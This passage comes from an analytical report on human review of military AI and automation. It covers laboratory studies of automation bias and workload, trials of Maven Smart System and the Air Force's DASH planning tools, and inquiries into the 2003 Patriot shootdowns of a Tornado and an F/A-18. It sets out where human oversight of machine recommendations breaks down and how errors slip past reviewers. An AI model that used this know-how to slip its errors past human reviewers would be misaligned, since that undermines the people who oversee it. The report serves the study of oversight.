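| No aid | 83% |
| Aid always right | 94% |
| Aid right 80% of the time | 89% |

On average, participants were right more often with the imperfect aid than without it, and more often than the aid itself, which is encouraging for human checking. But they always did the unaided trials first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. They also got 6 percent of decisions wrong when the aid was perfect and they only had to copy it.

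Wrong recommendations still made participants less accurate. If they handled the imperfect aid's correct recommendations as well as they had handled the perfect aid's, then to average 89 percent overall they must have been right about 69 percent of the time when the aid was wrong, compared with 83 percent without any aid. By this estimate, about one in seven wrong recommendations led them into an error they would otherwise have avoided. They had seen 50 correct recommendations in a row before the first wrong one, and the experimenters had told them only that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable.

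Parasuraman and colleagues chose participants by genotype, comparing people whose genes imply low or high activity of an enzyme that affects brain chemistry. The low-activity group checked the aid's advice more often and did better when the advice was wrong. Findings that link single genes to behaviour often fail to replicate, so this result is no basis for selecting operators. It is more useful to know that some people check much more than others, which a force could measure directly by testing them.

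### Is there a reliability below which an aid is useless?

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, combined 35 results from 20 studies and fitted a line relating an aid's reliability to how much it helped. The benefit fell to zero at a reliability of about 70 percent, and below that people tended to do worse with the aid than without it. Reliability mattered more when people were busy, presumably because they then relied on the aid regardless of how reliable it was.

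Writers often cite the figure as a rule for designers, but more recent work gives reasons to be careful with it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, describe it as a range of 70 to 75 percent. In their experiment, 36 students had two seconds to decide whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. They had an aid that was right 82 percent of the time, one that was right 50 percent of the time, or no aid. Although the 50 percent aid was far below that range, the students were about as accurate with it as without it, but slower. They received feedback after every trial, and a different cartoon character represented each aid, so they could quickly learn which one to ignore.

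People find harmful advice harder to ignore when nobody reveals the right answers. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), 295 people judged whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. The research team included members of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Each face came with guidance, supposedly from an AI or from other people, which was right for 40 faces and wrong for the other 40. Participants followed the guidance for about 13 more faces when it was right than when it was wrong, which works out to 66 percent correct overall. In an earlier study, people who judged the same faces without guidance averaged about 71 percent.

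The useless guidance may account for little of that gap. Pearson and colleagues picked the faces partly because people in the earlier study had done well on them, and scores on faces chosen this way usually fall in a repeat test. The study showed more clearly that, among people given supposed AI guidance, those with more positive attitudes towards AI were worse at telling real faces from fake ones. Trust in other people made no such difference among those who thought the guidance was human.

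The threshold also depends on the task. With two possible answers, an aid that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss. The artillery task has up to 18 possible pairings, so an aid that is right 60 percent of the time gives operators a lot of information, even though it falls below the threshold. An aid can also help people who are more accurate than it is, as the 80 percent aid may have done, as long as it makes mistakes on different cases than they do.

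For targeting software, it isn't obvious whether to compare the 70 percent figure with overall accuracy or with the share of flags that are right. In the farmland example, the software is 95 percent accurate overall, but only 27 percent of its flags are right. Reviewers see only the flags, so they experience software that is right 27 percent of the time.

### What workload does to the quality of review

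Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, measured how human accuracy changes as workload increases. Participants watched a simulated radar screen and clicked on moving objects to see details such as speed, altitude, origin and weapons. They then labelled each object hostile or non-hostile by following a decision tree, a branching series of tests on those details. Someone who followed the tree perfectly would recognise 87 percent of hostile objects and mislabel 4.6 percent of the others as hostile.

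In the first experiment, people worked through 24 two-minute rounds with 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects. Each object took 9 to 15 seconds, so most people couldn't finish the busiest rounds, and the computer randomly labelled whatever was left. Accuracy fell as the number of objects rose. A very simple model assumes that a person classifies ten objects properly in two minutes and a coin toss decides the rest. Its results are within ten percentage points of the measurements. The table compares this model's results with those of software that follows a cruder decision tree.

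| Who classifies | Hostile objects recognised | Harmless objects called hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Person, up to 10 objects | 87% | 5% |
| Person, 12 objects | 81% | 12% |
| Person, 15 objects | 75% | 20% |
| Software, any number | 81% | 18% |

With ten objects the person is clearly better than the software, but with 15 the person is worse on both measures. In this model the person still judges the objects they finish just as well, but they run out of time, and the coin tosses for the rest lower the average. If the unfinished objects had kept the software's label, the person and software together would have recognised 85 percent of hostile objects and mislabelled 9 percent of harmless ones in the 15-object case, which is better than the software alone.

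An armed force therefore has to decide in advance what happens to the cases its reviewers don't have time to check. For these cases, it matters a great deal whether the system needs a human's approval to attack (a human "in the loop") or attacks unless a human stops it (a human "on the loop"). Holding back every unreviewed attack protects harmless vehicles but lets real launchers go.

Kaza and colleagues then tested a way to use limited human time better. For each object, the software calculates the expected loss from deciding by itself and subtracts the expected loss from giving the object to a person who already has a certain number of others to assess. It ranks the objects by this difference, repeats the calculation for every permitted workload and picks the workload with the largest total reduction in expected loss.

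In the experiment, the penalty was 8 for a false alarm and 12 for a miss. If the software gives an object a 40 percent chance of being hostile, its best guess has an expected penalty of 4.8. Referring the object to a person who isn't overloaded would cut that to about 0.8. If the software puts the chance at 95 percent, its expected penalty is 0.4. Referral would raise that to 1.5, because even careful people following the tree miss 13 percent of hostile objects.

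Fifteen people took part in the comparison with blind referral, and the analysis covers the 14 who completed enough of their tasks. The blind policy sent them seven randomly chosen objects out of every 30, while the selective policy sent those where a human check was expected to help most, rarely more than nine. Total workloads were similar, at 84 objects under the blind policy and between 70 and 100 under the selective one. The selective policy produced lower error costs, so consistently that chance can't plausibly explain the difference. In separate computer simulations, it reduced these costs by at least 15 percent in each of 25 scenarios. A version that always referred the same number of objects did almost as well, and its fixed workload would make watch rosters easier to plan.

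Two features of the study inflate the result. The software's probabilities came from the known behaviour of its own decision tree, so they were trustworthy, but scores from software in the field may not be. The researchers also excluded participants who finished less than 55 percent of their work, including 10 of the 28 people in the first experiment, so the accuracy figures cover only those who kept up.

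Other evidence on workload is mixed. Lyell and Coiera linked automation bias to the mental effort a decision demands, and *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) cites work by Heudel and colleagues that found the bias especially strong under time pressure, in ambiguous cases and when the condition was rare. But *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment on software that warns of unsafe prescriptions, found that neither interruptions nor more complex cases affected it. Even in the easy cases, participants overlooked errors the software failed to flag and acted on warnings that were wrong. Some people will therefore fail to check even when a lighter workload gives them time.

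### Whether the pair beats the better partner

In five face-matching experiments, Carragher and Hancock (2022) tested whether a person and a machine together do better than either alone, as most people who defend human checking assume. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person after seeing the answer of a simulated recognition system that was more than 90 percent accurate. They did much better with the system than without it, but worse than the system would have done alone.

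Carragher and Hancock then made the system err only on pairs that people find easy, which unaided volunteers got right more than 89 percent of the time. Participants still often accepted these errors (automation bias), and in the same session they overruled many correct answers (algorithm aversion). Telling them to trust the system less would have led them to accept fewer errors but overrule more correct answers.

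Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, found a similar pattern across 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations, a small but clear loss, and it came mainly from tasks where people made decisions. Combining the two tended to improve on both when people were more accurate than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

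This supports part of the claim that less reliable systems need more human intervention, since people add most when they are better than the machine. It also casts doubt on the hope that people will make up for the failings of a machine more accurate than they are. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved greatly since then, so the machine will now be more accurate than the person in more of these tasks. A military image analyst may still do better when the software was not trained on images of the enemy's new vehicle, or when the analyst has a radio intercept that the software lacks.

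Douer and Meyer compare their model with real behaviour in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. In two laboratory experiments, volunteers classified objects with the help of systems of differing ability. Douer and Meyer calculated each person's theoretical share of the outcome, measured the actual share from their decisions and asked how responsible they felt. Both the measured share and the felt responsibility correlated strongly with the theoretical share. The better the machine was relative to the person, the less the person contributed and the less responsible they felt.

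Douer and Meyer's volunteers departed from the theory in one situation. Those who were poor at the task but had an excellent system overruled it too often, so their share of the outcome was larger than ideal and the results were worse. This seems to contradict the flight simulator experiment, where people intervened too little. The difference may be that the volunteers had to give an answer for every object, which encourages second-guessing, while the simulator pilots had to shift their attention from flying to notice that anything was wrong.

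People's confidence in their work can be a poorer guide than their sense of responsibility. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. The AI made them more confident even when it had led them from a right answer to a wrong one. In about a third of cases, their confidence rose without justification. A commander may therefore learn very little from asking a reviewer how sure they are.

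### Fewer errors, and a smaller share of them caught

In both the formal models and the experiments, operators intervene less as machines improve. For an ideal reviewer, this is the best policy, even though it means catching a smaller share of a better machine's errors. It was a problem in the flight simulator, where people missed failures because they had stopped looking.

Whether reviewers' lost vigilance cancels out the benefit of a more accurate machine depends on how many errors they still catch. Suppose software makes 100 false calls in every thousand and reviewers catch 60 of them, leaving 40. Engineers then halve the false calls to 50. If the reviewers relax and catch only 10, 40 still remain, and the improvement has prevented no wrong strikes. If they catch 20, only 30 remain, so the force is better off even though the share caught has fallen from 60 to 40 percent. A decline in monitoring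 is therefore a reason to expect less from a software upgrade than its accuracy figures alone would suggest, but rarely a reason to prefer the old software.

The decline makes an operator's record hard to interpret. An operator who overrules two calls in a thousand may have caught both of the machine's errors or only two of twenty, and the log looks the same either way. Experimenters can tell the difference only because they planted the errors themselves. A force that wants to know how good its reviewers are would have to plant known false calls in its exercises.

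### From volunteers to combat

Many participants in these experiments were students or paid volunteers, and professionals might do better. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports a test of this by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

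| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a lot when the suggestion was wrong but made almost no difference when it was right, so a force that tested its analysts only on routine cases would not learn which of them were good at catching errors. Even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, likewise concludes that experts are susceptible, that simple practice does not cure complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Automation bias also affects teams, so adding a second reviewer does not fully solve the problem. Kahn and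 colleagues' comparison of West Point cadets with civilians provides some evidence that military education helps.

The high error rates used in the laboratory are another reason for caution. Experimenters make machines fail in 20, 30 or even 50 percent of cases because they need enough failures to count. If a machine erred once in a thousand decisions, a volunteer who took ten seconds over each decision would have to work for about 56 hours to encounter 20 failures. The experiments therefore provide the least evidence about very reliable systems, where the worry about inattention is greatest. Extrapolating from them suggests that people would catch an even smaller share of these systems' errors, but the results don't support a precise figure.

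Combat also differs from these experiments in ways that could make operators more or less likely to catch a machine's errors. Pearson and colleagues paid participants the same regardless of performance, whereas a soldier who might kill a family by mistake has much stronger reasons to check. But the soldier may also be exhausted, under fire and afraid that hesitating will get friends killed. Zhang and colleagues' students learned after every trial whether they had been right, while an analyst may never find out that a vehicle destroyed as a launcher was actually a lorry. Without that feedback, an operator is unlikely to notice that the software has become less reliable.

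No simulated enemy tried to deceive anyone, and the experimenters knew the correct label for every object. Real targeting decisions include whether an attack is proportionate and whether the man beside the truck is a fighter, which have no known correct answers to score against. The experiments are better evidence about the comparisons they made, such as displaying information versus recommending a decision, or selective versus blind referral, than about how many errors a targeting cell would miss.

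## Trials with cadets, soldiers and military staffs

Soldiers train to identify targets under pressure, so they might check a machine more carefully than the students and paid volunteers in most laboratory experiments. Two related studies tested people on a simple military task, deciding whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile. US forces have also tried AI in exercises, where the work is more realistic but the published results are mostly about speed.

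### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and were told after each one whether they were right. They then identified ten more, with some features obscured and 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft. After most answers they received advice from a supposed teammate and could change their minds.

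The experiment had nine conditions. Eight of them varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, was extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and was right or wrong. In the ninth, participants got no advice and had to keep their first answer. The survey software picked a condition at random each time, so both the AI and the human analyst were right only about half the time. Participants couldn't know this, because the feedback stopped after the practice rounds.

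Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answer on an AI's advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with a little more background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The peak came at about the average level of background, which was low. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

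These percentages count a switch from wrong to right the same as a switch from right to wrong, so the curve shows who relied on the AI most but only suggests who relied on it too much. Participants who had done badly in practice provide better evidence. Among those with little AI background, only about half of the switches that changed whether the answer was right were improvements, compared with nearly 70 percent among those with the most.

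### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They invited 529 students on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a very small amount of course credit. The comparison group was the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Measure | Public | Cadets |
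|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer, all rounds with advice | 23% | 14% |
| Changed answer, second measure | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Second measure, well-tested adviser | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Second measure, adviser still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, easier rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, only when the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

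The paper reports two sets of switching rates. The first, 23 and 14 percent, counts every changed answer in every round with advice. The rates in the second set are about half as high, and Kahn and colleagues don't explain which rounds or changes they include. Rates can be compared within either set, but not between the two.

On both measures, cadets changed their answers less often than civilians. They switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing, while civilians of the same age hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets. This is some of the best evidence that military users will rely less on a system when they know it is less reliable. But the cadets were responding to a description, and adjusting trust in this way helps only if the description is accurate.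 In this experiment, the "well-tested" advisers were wrong just as often as the others.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias by counting how often participants switched to a wrong answer because the AI recommended it. They counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Civilians made this mistake in 9 percent of rounds and cadets in 3.9 percent, but these percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could make it. When the AI was wrong, the rates were 18.2 percent for civilians and 8.3 percent for cadets, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI.

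Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected the AI's correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and conclude that cadets are as prone to algorithm aversion as civilians. That figure is probably misleading. They say the analysis covers rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals (1,592 rounds for civilians and 516 for cadets) are close to the expected number of all easier rounds with AI advice. The AI was right in about half of those rounds, so if the totals include all of them, 45 percent would mean that participants rejected nine in ten correct recommendations. In most of those cases, the participant had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

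It isn't clear that military education explains the cadets' advantage. Civilians got 52 percent of the practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing, and someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little reason to trust their own answer over an AI's. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be difficulty with the task. The gap remains large after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice aircraft measure ability only roughly. In the same analysis, AI background had no clear effect on the bias, which counts against the idea that cadets did better because West Point teaches them about AI. The academy also selects its students carefully, and the cadets who volunteered may have been more conscientious than the rest.

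The two surveys were also three years apart, and the civilians took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. That is true, but people's willingness to accept an AI's advice may have changed a lot in those years.

The participants were cadets in their early twenties, not experienced officers, and a 12-minute survey could not reproduce the fear or exhaustion of combat. The survey also tested only one form of automation bias. Participants always had to give their own answer first, so the test could not show whether people overlook a hostile aircraft when the AI fails to mention it.

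### The Maven Smart System in exercises

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into military intelligence, and the targeting software Maven Smart System grew out of it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the data workload the system was meant to reduce. An executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

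The software puts these sources on one map. By 2024, the version at the US command for the Middle East drew on 179 of them. In Pentagon demonstrations, a user selects an object that the image-recognition software has flagged and compares the available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user then orders the attack and watches the result on the same screen. US forces used the system heavily in the 2026 war against Iran.

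Less information is public about how often Maven is right. In tests that became public in 2024, it correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. These figures don't separate false alarms from misses, so they don't show how many of Maven's flags were wrong. They do suggest that the analysts were more accurate than Maven, and laboratory experiments found that people add most to a machine's work when they are more accurate than the machine.

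Maven's accuracy also depended heavily on where it was used. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the project, reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan succeeded only 30 percent of the time in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty ground. The software also performed poorly in snow in Ukraine and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Training one algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images, which a force is unlikely to have when it arrives somewhere new.

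Soldiers can sometimes notice when software becomes less reliable. CSET describes how troops in the exercises saw the software getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. This is more encouraging than the flight simulator experiment, but these soldiers were helping to develop the software and had engineers to consult. They were also attacking practice targets, so somebody knew what was really there.

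CSIS says that Maven has improved dramatically since 2024 and can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence is about speed and staff numbers. Manson's worry about cross-checking, which GZERO Media reported, suggests otherwise. Newer accuracy figures, broken down by terrain and type of error, would do a lot to settle the disagreement.

The best-known result from the exercises is that about 20 people with Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSET makes this claim and CSIS repeats it. CSET doesn't define "performance", which could mean the number of targets processed, the time each took or the share that staff identified correctly. CSET is also comparing an exercise with a war, in which the enemy was hiding and a mistake could kill civilians.

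Even if the claim is right, human attention per target may have fallen by less than a factor of 100. If the 2,000 people spent their time as Cukor describes, they did about as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts. Twenty people freed from gathering data could give each target up to a third as much thought as before. That is still a large cut, and it would be larger if the force used the time saved to attack more targets.

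Operators may also have little training in how the software fails. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (U.S. Army) describes plans for a standard eight-hour course for soldiers who will operate Maven. An official says the Army is introducing the system so fast that it has to deliver training as quickly as possible. Eight hours is enough to learn the controls, but probably not to see the software make many mistakes in different kinds of terrain.

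### Machines and staffs write battle plans

Maven mostly helps people find targets and choose which weapons to use against them. The US Air Force has also tested software that proposes more complicated plans, in a series of tests called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software companies usually have about two weeks to build a tool, and military crews then work on simulated problems with and without AI.

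| Experiment | Speed of machines | Speed of people | Quality of the plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, 2025 | Seven times faster | No figure given | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH 2, 2025 | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | Machines "on par" with people |
| DASH 3, 2025 | Under a minute | About 19 minutes | Best tool 97% valid, people 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | Faster, no figure given | No figure given | No figure given |
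| Latest DASH | No figure given | No figure given | No figure given |

CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* quotes the colonel in charge of the first experiment as saying that machine support can improve the quality of decisions as well as their speed. The result reported in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) was more modest on quality. The Air Force claimed that AI made planning seven times faster without causing more mistakes.

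In DASH 2, the tools had to choose the best available weapon for each target. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, told Breaking Defense that not all of the tools' plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as overlooking which sensor a weapon needs in particular weather. In the official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley writes that the tools were about as accurate as people. Both accounts can be true, because the people's plans may not all have been viable either. Henley adds that in one case, changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to over 90 percent.

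The number of plans also makes checking harder. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, 90 of every 300 wouldn't work. Nobody would read all 300, so the plans a commander sees would depend largely on how the software ranks them. A commander who received three at random would have about a two in three chance of getting at least one that wouldn't work. If the faults were as subtle as Claude described, finding them could take up much of the five minutes or so that the software had saved on each plan.

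In DASH 3, held in September 2025, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that AI produced plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. It also reports that 97 percent of the best AI tool's plans were valid, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made.

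This comparison favours the machines in several ways. It sets the best of several tools against typical human performance and doesn't report how the other tools did. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the series, gave more background in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of instructions and weapons data, which people forgot or misremembered under pressure. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted the written instructions into a form its software could use.

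Some of these conditions do resemble war, where staffs face new problems and have too much to read. The result is good evidence that software can track more constraints than a tired person can, but weaker evidence that it would do well with messy data. Henley also notes that the simulation didn't fully include weather, so human organisers imposed events such as airfield closures by hand. Claude gave weather as the example of what the tools had overlooked in DASH 2, so the 97 percent may come from a test that mostly left out a known weakness.

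The published results also don't show whether people caught the tools' mistakes, because neither account gives the share of plans that were valid after people had worked on them. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the AI's plans "80% solutions" that gave crews a starting point. A crew might have improved a weak tool's results considerably, but it might also have made the best tool's results worse by changing sound plans. Laboratory experiments give some reason to expect that harm, since people tended to make results worse when the AI was more accurate than they were. But checking that a plan leaves enough fuel is much easier than inventing the plan, so people who write valid plans only half the time could still be useful reviewers.

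Henley reports that participants' trust in the tools grew steadily during DASH 3 and treats this as a success. Growing trust is reasonable if a tool keeps producing good plans, but it is also how complacency begins. Without planted errors, the results can't show whether the tools had earned that trust or participants were becoming complacent.

More recent experiments have produced fewer figures. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) covers a larger follow-up in May 2026. Ohlund said early trends showed significantly faster decisions, although the analysis was unfinished. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) covers the latest DASH experiment, in which a member of the US Space Force led a mixed crew through scenarios that included sudden changes to the rules on when they could use force. Ohlund said the series was moving towards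 ambiguous problems that have "no perfect answer". A simple count of valid plans will be a weaker measure of the software's quality on such problems.

The tools in these trials are still experimental. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools in DASH 3 was ready for operational use, and that proposing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in producing a plan a force can carry out.

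### Whether anyone can grade a plan

*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a commentary by a researcher at the US Army War College, starts from the point that some military tasks have no perfect answer. Pfaff accepts that reliability is a good test for software that identifies enemy vehicles, because someone can in principle check whether an object was a tank. But nobody can know in advance whether a plan or a prediction of an enemy's intentions is right. People may still disagree afterwards, since the best available plan may fail and a badly reasoned one may succeed.

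Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A "puzzle" has a correct answer that more data and computing power can help to find. A "mystery" has no objectively correct answer, however much data anyone collects. For mysteries, he would stop asking whether the software is reliable and ask whether people and software together "fit" their surroundings. He divides this into three parts:

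- **Representation:** whether the system picks up what matters and presents it clearly.
- **Inference:** whether people and software together come up with plausible explanations that suit the situation.
- **Adaptation:** whether the explanations lead to timely decisions, and whether results cause the system to change its view.

Staffs would assess these repeatedly during an operation and watch for signs that their understanding was drifting away from events.

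The DASH results measure how many plans were valid, meaning that they could work, with enough fuel and a suitable weapon. A valid plan can still be a bad idea. Suppose software proposes bombing a bridge to stop an enemy column. The plan is valid if the aircraft can reach the bridge and the bomb can destroy it. But the attack achieves nothing if the enemy has already decided to cross somewhere else, and it does great harm if civilians need the bridge to escape. Even when 97 percent of the software's plans are valid, someone still has to judge whether a plan serves its purpose.

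But Pfaff draws the line between puzzles and mysteries too sharply. Most plans contain many puzzles, such as whether a tanker will arrive in time or a sensor can see through cloud. The DASH 2 errors that Claude described were puzzles. Testers can measure how often software gets such puzzles wrong, and much of the checking doesn't need a person, because a separate program can compare fuel and distance. That would leave the staff more time for questions about the plan's purpose.

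Even predictions about an enemy can be graded over many cases. If software gives an enemy brigade an 80 percent chance of crossing a river by Tuesday and the brigade doesn't cross, that one failure doesn't prove the forecast wrong. But if only 50 of 100 forecasts made at 80 percent come true, the software's estimates are too high. The record will be imperfect because situations in war rarely repeat exactly and enemies react to what their opponents do. It would still help a commander more than no record, and forces could add to it by having experienced officers compare plans without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote them.

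Fit is also a hard test to use, because Pfaff sets no level at which it becomes too poor to continue. Two officers could watch the same operation and disagree about whether the software's explanations were plausible. He compares a military system to a predator, which doesn't have to catch all its prey, only enough to survive. But a force that attacks the wrong people kills them, which is a much more serious error than missing prey, so "good enough" needs a stated limit on that kind of error.

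Pfaff also repeats an argument by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. On this view, systems that fail more often are typically safer. That is unlikely to be true in general, because lost vigilance rarely cancels out the whole benefit of a more accurate machine.

The argument is stronger when conditions change. Staff who stopped checking Maven's models when the models worked well in one country would be poorly prepared if accuracy fell to 30 percent in the next. The argument is also stronger if commanders respond to better software by ordering many more attacks, since the total number of wrong strikes can then rise even though the error rate is lower. Ten times as many attacks at a 1 percent error rate would mistakenly kill or injure people more often than the original number at 2 percent.

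Pfaff's proposal would be most useful if staffs made a habit of keeping records. Before an operation, they could write down what the software predicted, what they changed and what they expected to happen. Afterwards, they could compare these notes with what happened, including cases where they overruled the software and were wrong.

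## Accident inquiries: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and Iran Air Flight 655

The published trials rarely show whether operators caught a machine's mistakes. Accident investigations give much more detail about what people saw and did, but they cover only the few cases where a check failed and people died.

Writers on automation bias often cite three shootdowns. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the Navy's Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The usual explanation is that the Patriot crews trusted their system too much and the Vincennes crew trusted theirs too little. The inquiries support this explanation much better for the Patriot crews than for the Vincennes crew.

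### Patriot's two modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station where a crew watches objects on a screen. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if a person authorises it (a human in the loop), while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it (a human on the loop).

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, says engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard. Safeguard was an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower airspace, where friendly aircraft fly and mistakes are much easier to make. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

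In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for people to handle each step. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was pleased with the results and kept relying on the mode despite Hawley's warnings. By 2002 official guidance had made it the default, according to the CSET study *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024).

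### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. Their screen marked the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer with a code, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

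The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the eight contributory factors that the British board of inquiry listed. One was that the criteria programmed into Patriot's computer covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, which made them broad enough to fit a descending jet that didn't answer an IFF signal. The board thought the Army should have narrowed them to the threat from Iraq.

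Two identification checks failed. The Tornado's IFF equipment did not answer on Mode 4, the encrypted channel, because of a fault, probably in its power supply, that triggered no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded those codes into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly.

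The board also found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting is hard for people who believe a missile is about to hit them, and the Army had trained these crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and did not focus on recognising false alarms.

American investigators gave a simpler explanation. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense' (2004)* reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed IFF equipment and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed procedures. This explanation is consistent with the British findings but omits the weaknesses that allowed the equipment failure to lead to two deaths.

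The accounts differ on how much of the decision was human. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, and Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the 2003 incidents a person in semi-automatic mode confirmed a wrong identification. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic. If the crew did approve the launch at the Tornado, human review did not prevent the shootdown. The crew had almost no information that the machine lacked, and in the formal models review is nearly worthless under that condition.

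### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode without being able to fire.

On 2 April, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the director had either forgotten or never known, so the first launcher to become ready fired.

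There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor to hit. Its seeker, which turns on near the end of the flight, locked on to an F/A-18 that happened to be there. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and died instantly, according to The Register (2004).

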